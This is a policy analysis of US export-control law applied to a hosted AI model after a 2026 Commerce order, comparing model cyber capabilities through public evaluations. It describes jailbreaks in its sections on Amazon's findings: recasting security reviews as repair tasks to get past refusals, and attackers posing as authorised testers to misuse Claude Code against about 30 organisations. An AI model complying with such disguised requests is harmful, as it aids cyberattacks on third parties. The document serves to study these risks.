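Foreign availability is a reason to lift a control, whereas publication takes an item outside the EAR altogether. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include open libraries, conferences, public websites, and subscriptions that anyone can buy.

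The Harvard Law Review described this rule as an exception for widely disseminated software and suggested that it gave Anthropic "a plausible out". Fable 5 was in wide use.

But wide use of a service does not publish the software behind it. Subscribers to Fable 5 receive only its answers, whereas journal subscribers receive the articles themselves and can lend them to a friend. The same Harvard Law Review essay uses this fact to argue that access is not an export, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could have published software that none of its customers has received.

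The regulation's other condition, that further dissemination be unrestricted, is also a problem. Anthropic restricts dissemination by using classifiers against distillation, because it does not want customers to reproduce the model and pass it on. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a guide for researchers, describes publicly available material as including information on a website "with no access controls", but Fable 5 has several such controls.

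Commerce's own theory makes the suggestion somewhat more plausible. To cover foreign users in the United States, Commerce would have to maintain that each reply released the model's technology to the user. If so, Anthropic had been releasing that technology to the general public since 9 June. Anthropic could have argued that the replies reveal none of the technology or, if they do reveal it, that they reveal it to everyone. The second argument would still face the problem of further dissemination, but Commerce would have to explain why a release to the whole world was not publication.

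The exclusion is more useful for individual answers. If Fable 5 repeats an exploit that a security researcher has already posted online, the answer contains published information. An exploit that the model writes for one customer is unpublished, because nobody else has seen it. It remains unpublished even though GPT-5.5 could write the same code on request.

An open-weight model, by contrast, fits the exclusion well because its developer posts the weights for anyone to download. But the exclusion covers only the published model, so a closed model with the same abilities remains subject to the EAR.

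The table shows how differently the two kinds of rival model fare under these rules.

| Rule | What officials have to ask | Does an American hosted rival count? | Does a foreign open-weight rival count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA's policy on unilateral controls | Are such items widely available from foreign sources? | No | Yes, but the control may continue |
| ECRA's factors for emerging technology | How far has the technology developed abroad, and would a control limit its spread? | Yes, on whether a control would work | Yes, on both points |
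| Foreign availability (Part 768) | Do foreign sources supply enough of a comparable item? | No | Yes, if it is good enough |
| Published exclusion (section 734.7) | Is this particular item public? | No | No, though the rival itself is outside the EAR |

### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has tried before to control software that was already circulating. In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, under the same rules as missiles. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

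By then PGP was widely available in any ordinary sense. It was the same program everywhere, so no one had to argue over whether a rival program was comparable. MIT Press had printed its source code as a book, since the government did not usually treat books as munitions.

In 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting a cryptography textbook that contained printed source code. Officials told him that the book could leave the country but that a disk with the same code could not. Karn sued and lost in the district court in 1996. The government argued that code on a disk is ready for a computer to use, whereas someone first has to type in or scan code printed in a book.

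Two other plaintiffs did better. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish its source code and discuss it freely. A federal judge held that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his source code and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules.

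These judges relied on the programmers' right to publish. They did not hold that the government loses its power over a technology once foreigners can get it elsewhere. President Clinton had rejected that idea in Executive Order 13026 of November 1996, which moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. He determined in the order that exporting encryption could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad.

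Clinton also kept the rules on foreign availability from applying to the encryption items he transferred, and BIS still exempts those items from any mandatory review of foreign availability. The exclusion for published material did not cover encryption software either. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still included a warning that its guidance on publication did not apply to the software he had transferred.

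The 1996 transfer moved encryption to a less restrictive set of rules, but Clinton kept the licence requirement and expressly refused to treat the availability of foreign products as decisive. This complicates the lesson that critics of the June order draw from this history. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the transfer to the discovery that nobody could contain published mathematics.

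The government loosened its encryption controls in stages. In January 2000, Commerce allowed people to post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government, and relaxed the rules for commercial products. In 2011, BIS removed some publicly available encryption software from the EAR, including mass-market programs with keys longer than 64 bits. BIS reasoned that anyone could already download such software without restriction, so removing it would have "no effect on export control policy", according to Mondaq (2011).

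That is close to Anthropic's argument, and BIS accepted it, but only twenty years after Zimmermann released PGP and only for software that was public. BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* now lists free apps posted online as a common example of items outside the rules. The eCFR still has an exception that keeps some published encryption software under control, and a newer one for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm. Commerce can evidently remove a category from the exclusion for published material when it is more concerned about what the code does than about who has already read it.

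Fable 5 is less like encryption than an open-weight model is. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user within hours, whereas Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP. The encryption controls eventually weakened because nobody could retrieve the copies already in circulation. Fable 5 raises that problem only through rival models that share its capability.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

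A later attempt came closer to the subject of Amazon's report. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of items to control, and each member puts those lists into its own law. In December 2013 its 41 members added controls relating to "intrusion software", partly because companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled the systems and programs for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

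That last part caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser often writes a working exploit to prove the flaw is real, and sends it to the browser's maker with an explanation. If the maker is abroad, the researcher may have exported technology for developing intrusion software. In Luta Security's account, Moussouris recalls that the language inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence, and threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders".

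BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with no general exception for defensive work. Many security researchers and software companies objected, partly because the rule would also have covered penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to its partners to renegotiate the wording.

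Moussouris was part of the American technical group that worked on this for years. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Both terms cover exchanges with the people or organisations responsible for fixing the problem. BIS adopted these exemptions in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule also added a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports.

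The researchers argued that defenders in different countries have to share the same dangerous information quickly, because a flaw in a common program exposes everyone who uses it. The exemptions therefore depend on who receives the information and why, and they would apply even to an exploit that nobody else had discovered. The spread of knowledge mattered differently here than it had for encryption, because the researchers did not need to show that foreign attackers already had equivalent exploits.

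Lutnick's letter contained no such exemption. A foreign software maintainer who asked Fable 5 to repair a flaw needed a licence, as did a foreign intelligence officer. At Anthropic's request, Moussouris had read the research paper behind the dispute, and she concluded that its prompts were defensive requests of the kind her group had worked to protect. She strongly opposed the order, but her account of the earlier rule matches what happened to it.

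Commerce would have had some difficulty copying the exemptions for a hosted model. A researcher who emails a flaw to a browser's maker knows who will receive it, but Anthropic can't be sure who is using its models. In November 2025 it reported with high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus article. An exemption for defensive work would have to deal with users who claim it falsely.

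### The control on model weights, ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a control specifically for AI models. BIS added the weights of advanced models to its list of controlled items under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry was part of a larger set of rules, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that also covered chips and data centres.

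According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control initially applied to closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, if their training had taken at least 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). These operations are the individual calculations a developer's chips perform during training.

BIS then excluded open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold. If someone released a more powerful open-weight model, more closed models would fall outside the control without BIS having to amend the rule.

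The second exclusion is the closest American export law has come to Anthropic's argument. It could exempt a model whose own weights were secret, which the published exclusion could not do. Unlike Part 768, it did not require the alternative to come from abroad. BIS accepted that there was little point in controlling a closed model's weights if a foreign buyer could download a better model for free, whether an American or a Chinese developer had posted it.

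Even so, GPT-5.5 would not have helped Anthropic under this rule, because it is also a closed model, and BIS compared closed models only with models whose weights were already out of the government's control. A second closed model with the same capability would normally be a reason to control both.

For Fable 5 to escape control, Anthropic would have needed an open-weight model that was more powerful, probably overall and not just at cyberattacks. An open-weight model could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report and still be weaker than Fable 5 at most other things, in which case Fable 5 would stay under control. Conversely, a closed model that was unusually good at cyberattacks but mediocre elsewhere might escape control because a more powerful general model was free to download.

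The training threshold is similarly weak as a way to target a particular danger. It measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer with a more efficient method could stay below 10^26 operations and still produce a model that finds software flaws better than one above the threshold.

4E091 also restricted less than Lutnick's letter, which required Anthropic to get permission before a Canadian could use Fable 5. The rule controlled only the weights, and a licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send closed weights abroad, except to countries under an arms embargo. So even if the rule had been in full effect in June 2026, Anthropic could have moved Fable 5's weights to a data centre in Canada without applying for an individual licence, provided it met the security conditions.

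Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091. BIS had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to prepare for most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported. Chipmakers and foreign governments had complained mainly about the limits on chips. Commerce's explanation, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, was that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", and it did not address the comparison with open-weight models.

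The rule's text stayed in the EAR for eighteen months after that point, though many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's essay on the June order, treat that point as the rule's end.

BIS removed the control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to advanced chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and rescinds the regulations that implemented it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the deletions include ECCN 4E091, although BIS kept a few other parts of the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS removed a companion provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American chip technology.

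## Could other models do what Fable 5 did?

Every rule on availability requires comparing Fable 5 with some alternative. On 12 June Anthropic made a fairly narrow comparison, covering only what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The company wrote that "the level of capability displayed there is widely available from other models", according to the Foreign Policy In Focus article. That could be true even if the same bypass would have given a more ambitious user much more than Amazon got, or if no rival model came close to Fable 5's full capability.

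The public debate often conflated these claims. The article itself goes on to say that the order achieved little because "the same broad capability" remained available through GPT-5.5. The evidence that other models could match Amazon's results is fairly good, but there is much less evidence on how far the bypass reached. The best outside tests from before the order put Anthropic's full model somewhat ahead of rival models.

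### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Moussouris, the security expert who read it at Anthropic's request. She wrote in her post for Luta Security that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model open-source programs with flaws that public catalogues already listed, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked outright for a security review, but cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

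Anthropic, which reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, described the result in more serious terms, saying that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, had produced code showing how to exploit one. The two descriptions are compatible, because a test of a repair often attempts the attack and checks that it fails. Running the same script against an unrepaired copy demonstrates the exploit. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, also notes that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

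Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave officials a graver account. He told them his staff had obtained information that people could use in serious cyberattacks, according to Mail.ru's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The administration then did its own check, but Lutnick's letter did not include the findings. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also says the researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. It discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

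Jassy and Moussouris may well have been describing the same pages. Exploit code for a known flaw can be used to attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix, so the information could have been dangerous without being new. Such code is also routine material for the people who write fixes.

All of these witnesses have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the report, and she campaigned publicly against the order, but she also put her name to specific factual claims that Amazon and the government were in a position to contradict. Kahn, citing Axios, says the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. According to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, Amazon had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could add another $20 billion, which makes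 it hard to dismiss the report as an attack by a rival.

### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do the same things and published the results on the day the controls ended. It found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities. Those models included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The eight were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

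Haiku 4.5 is the most revealing model in this result because it is a small, cheap model from 2025. If it can write the demonstration, then the demonstration didn't require anything close to the full power of Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 also matters, because no American official could withdraw it.

Anthropic published almost nothing about its method. It did not give the number of vulnerabilities, the tools each model had, the number of attempts, or its standard for treating two results as the same. It also did not say whether its testers had told the models where to look.

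These details could change what the result means. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts "could" produce the demonstration, but an attacker would find it much less useful than one that succeeds every time. A model that reports a hundred suspected flaws, three of them real, has found those three, but someone still has to sort them from the rest. Anthropic also listed all eight models as able to write the exploit but only three as able to find the flaws. Perhaps the smaller models could write the exploit only after someone had pointed out the flaw.

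Memory is a further complication. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests of a Chinese open-weight model by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source code, and memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original program can presumably find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed.

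The same problem could affect the catalogued flaws in Amazon's material, which models may have read about during training, but not the flaws planted in new code. If the models did rely on memory, Anthropic's claim about the disclosed results would be stronger, since the information would have been public before Fable 5 produced it. But the replication would then be a poor guide to how well any of these models finds uncatalogued flaws.

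One detail of Anthropic's fix is consistent with its account. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 is on both of Anthropic's lists. So the government accepted a fix that sends the user to a model that, according to Anthropic, can find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Anthropic didn't report how often the models refused, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.8 would agree to do so. The fix makes more sense if officials were worried about what else the technique might get from Fable 5, and not only about the particular results in Amazon's report.

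About 100 security professionals outside Anthropic supported the company's claim in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though their support is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many signatories. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the startup Corridor, organised the letter, and Kahn lists signatories from Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos. The signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the reported results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

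According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. They were judging a description of it against their daily experience with these models. That experience is some evidence, especially since Anthropic's later tests supported their view, but it isn't a second replication. Many of them also use such models at work and had just lost access to one.

### How far the bypass reached

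Anthropic said that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" and gave access only to routine defensive work. Kahn reached a similar view from Moussouris's description. Mythos had attracted attention because it could find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack by itself, and nothing Moussouris described went that far.

But these descriptions cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a determined attacker might have obtained more. The researchers worked with flaws they already knew about, so they could see at once whether the model had found the right thing. This is sensible for checking whether a safeguard blocks a request, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the bypass would help an attacker, because weak and strong models may all find the same easy flaws.

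Once a request gets past the classifiers, the answer comes from the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in the same post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If someone had used the same technique on a large program that experts had already searched thoroughly, Fable 5 might have found flaws that Opus 4.8 or Kimi K2.7 would miss, and the request would have looked just as innocent.

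Anthropic could test this with a fairly simple experiment, applying the technique to difficult code and comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 found about as many flaws as Mythos 5, the bypass would have unlocked the full ability to find flaws, though not necessarily the ability to build attacks from them. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's description would be right. Anthropic's account of 30 June does not include this comparison.

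Some evidence supports Anthropic's position. Its classifiers also look for clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, so a user who obtained repairs this way would probably have faced further obstacles to carrying out an attack. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. However, this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose own product was at issue, and even a narrow jailbreak could be serious if it let users discover unknown flaws.

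CyberScoop also reports that a second researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic classified every jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor, but its published comparison with other models covers only Amazon's results.

### How the full model compared with its rivals

The best outside evidence on overall ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It depends on developers for early access, but it had no stake in the dispute over the order.

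AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model being tested starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

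OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first figure for it, 2 completed attacks in 10. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* the scores are 6 in 10 for that version and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. (The Foreign Policy In Focus article gives GPT-5.5 only 1 in 10, which matches neither figure.)

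A difference between 6 and 3 successes is weak evidence that one model is better when each had only ten attempts. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. But another sign of a lead is that the newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed nearly the same on shorter tasks. AISI had six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a tight token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time, so the tasks had become too easy to separate the two models.

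How much the remaining gap matters depends on the target. An attacker who can retry freely does not need the better model, because a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Retrying is harmless on AISI's range, where nobody is watching and alerts carry no penalty. On a well-defended network, a failed attempt may get the attacker caught, so reliability matters much more.

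These tests, too, were of Mythos Preview, while the June order concerned its successor. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 was better than any other model is hard to reconcile with the open letter, whose signatories wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call its model the best, and the signatories had a reason to play down its lead. AISI's results suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5, but not by much.

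Mythos 5's lead seems to have been short. In July, AISI published another chart of results on The Last Ones, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models widely that month, after the government had previewed them. A comparable or better American model was therefore on the market within weeks of the order's end, but not when Lutnick signed the order.

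When AISI and its American counterpart compared models in July, they switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure the most those models could do. The versions on the market have those safeguards on, so a hostile user can get the measured ability of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol only by getting past OpenAI's protections, just as they would have to get past Fable 5's. An open-weight model has no such barrier, so it is the more important comparison for anyone who says that the full ability was already out of the government's control.

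### How far open-weight models trail

Eight days before the order, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only 5 to 7 months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the first public measurement in July. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

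The range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June while the order was in force, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also notes that a model may stall because it can't sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks the technical skill.

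GLM-5.2 did not come close to GPT-5.5 on AISI's cyber tests, although Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described it as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic ability (carrying out long tasks independently).

A model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can manage tasks only about a third to a half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI warned that its July figures were not a prediction of whether open models would do the same.

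Kimi K3, the next open model, got part of the way to matching Fable 5. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July, with the weights due to follow within two weeks. UK AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic had announced the first model to do so. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. The table collects the published results on this network.

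| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | – | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models in the Kimi K3 comparison | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 | – |
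| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The two institutes found a much wider gap in writing exploits. They gave models 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

In Anthropic's replication, Kimi K2.7 had reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report, but its successor could not write a single complete exploit for these harder targets. So Amazon's exploit was well within the reach of open models, but they mostly lacked the abilities that made Mythos worrying.

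Other tests from the summer had similar results. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could solve some of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's own benchmark. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve its scenarios in early 2026.

In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. That would put August's best open model level with the best closed models from about January or February, before Mythos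 Preview.

By the autumn, open models could do some of what Kimi K3 could not. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows where the flaw is, but it is still real offensive work on a well-defended program.

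In November, an Israeli security company called A Security tested models on web applications it had built for the test, so no model could have seen the code before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run. Both matched or beat five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Security ran every model inside its own attack system and tested none of Anthropic's. Still, finding planted flaws is close to what Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to do, and by November open models did it at least as well as several leading closed ones.

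If the lag AISI measured in July held, an open model would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027, broadly as Moussouris had predicted.

The best models have improved since then. In December, AISI reported results on a harder simulated network, which had automated defences but no human defenders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, said open-weight models trail the best models by 4 to 6 months, and he expected open models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

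## Does wide availability make a control pointless?

Anthropic's replication gives fairly good support to its claim that other models could match the results in Amazon's report. Concluding from this that the June order was pointless takes a further argument, which critics of the order mostly left unstated. It goes roughly like this:

1. A control on a model prevents harm only by keeping the model from people who would misuse it.
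2. Someone who loses access to one model will switch to another of similar ability, if there is one.
3. If many models have similar ability, a control on one of them therefore denies very little to anyone who would misuse it.
4. The control still burdens lawful users, so it does more harm than good.

Steps 2 and 4 are the doubtful ones. Models of similar ability may differ a lot in price and reliability, and lawful users can switch models too.

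### Two tests for controlling a model

Three days after the order, Hoefer described two tests a government could apply. Under an incremental-risk test, officials control a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based test, they control it because it has a sensitive capability, regardless of what other models can do. Anthropic's answer could be decisive under the incremental-risk test but is irrelevant under the capability-based one.

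Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for each answer. If a capability is available everywhere, controlling one more instance burdens American companies and allies and barely hinders a determined adversary. But nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is truly new may act too late. Acting without that proof makes the control broad, because nearly every frontier model can do something that an official could call sensitive.

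Hoefer also expects officials to drift towards the capability-based test because it is easier to administer. The incremental-risk test requires current knowledge of what models worldwide can do, and he doubts that the agencies have the expertise. CAISI already evaluates frontier models before release, but he points out that no published standard links particular findings to particular restrictions.

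### How much a control prevents

A simple calculation shows what the incremental-risk test measures:

*attacks prevented = attempts × (success rate with the controlled model − success rate with the best substitute)*

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month, and 30% succeed with the model that the government might control. If the best substitute succeeds 28% of the time, a control prevents 2 successful attacks a month. If the best substitute succeeds only 5% of the time, the control prevents 25.

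Substitutes also improve. Suppose the substitute gains five percentage points at the start of each new month until it matches the controlled model. The control then prevents 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 attacks in the five months before the 5% substitute catches up. The table gives the totals, including those for a control that lasts eighteen days, as the June order did.

| Substitute's initial success rate | Attacks prevented in 18 days | In the first month | Before the substitute catches up |
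|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | about 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 15 | 25 | 75 |

These figures are invented, but real tests have produced results at both extremes. All eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so the difference for that task is probably close to zero. When British and American evaluators used a set of Chrome exploits in July, the best American models succeeded on about half of them, while the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded on none.

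The formula assumes that the control keeps attackers away from the model. If half of them keep using it by registering as Americans, the control prevents half as much. Anthropic avoided that problem in June by switching the models off for everyone, which was also the option that disrupted lawful users most.

### What a control costs defenders

After the controls ended, Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the order had not delayed Chinese developers. She said they had kept working with GPT-5.5 and other strong models while defenders went without their best tool. She gave no evidence of what anyone did during the eighteen days of controls, though it would be surprising if the Chinese developers had stopped work.

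But defenders could also have turned to GPT-5.5. Suppose they use the controlled model to search for serious flaws 1,000 times a month, with the same success rates as the attackers. If they must use a substitute that succeeds 5% of the time instead, they find and repair 250 fewer flaws. If one in ten of those flaws leads to a successful attack, the control causes 25 attacks, as many as it prevents. With a substitute that succeeds 28% of the time, defenders repair 20 fewer flaws, and the control causes 2 attacks and prevents 2.

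A better substitute therefore shrinks the benefit of a control and the loss to defenders together, so it cannot by itself turn a good control into a bad one. The best reason to count wide availability against a control is that some other losses stay the same however good the substitute is. Companies have to rebuild products around a different model, and foreign employees lose access to their own employer's work. When a control prevents only 2 attacks, these losses can easily outweigh the benefit.

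Attackers and defenders may not have the same substitutes, either. An attacker can use whatever works, while a hospital may have rules against sending its code to a Chinese service and nobody on staff who can run an open-weight model. An exemption for vetted defenders, like the one Lutnick granted for Mythos 5 on 26 June, shifts the advantage towards defenders, but Luta Security objects that most of the organisations that need the help will never qualify. Moussouris also thinks that every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out. If she is right, the harm extends well beyond Anthropic's customers.

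### Price, speed and reliability

The example kept the number of attempts fixed, but an attacker with a cheap substitute can try more often. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs six times as many attempts per success as one that succeeds 30% of the time. According to Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25, about 89 times as much. If they had those success rates, and each attempt took a million output tokens, a success would cost about $6 with DeepSeek and $83 with Claude. The success rates are made up, but with prices so far apart, a much worse model could still cost less per success.

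Extra attempts don't help if the substitute never succeeds, as with Kimi K3 and the Chrome exploits. They also take time, and each failure may alert the target.

Step 2 of the argument, that people switch, also depends on their skill and is most plausible for professionals. An experienced hacker can supply the steps that a weaker model gets wrong, while a beginner may not manage to get an open-weight model running. A control on the easiest model to use therefore probably restricts amateurs more than it restricts a foreign intelligence service, but the threat Lutnick cited was foreign military intelligence.

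### Delay and irreversible spread

A control may be worth having even if it fails within months. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products, but the warning fits the lag of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute measured for open-weight models.

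That lag also limits how long a control can delay access to the capability. If Commerce restricted every leading closed model, open-weight models would still reach the same level four to seven months later, assuming the lag held. A control on Fable 5 alone could cause a shorter delay, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was outperforming Mythos 5 on a British test by July.

The extra time is useful only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, and they would want the best models for that work. OpenAI tried to provide for this in September, when it planned a broad release of its Astra model but said it would at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders in such a programme get a head start, which the June order did not initially give anyone.

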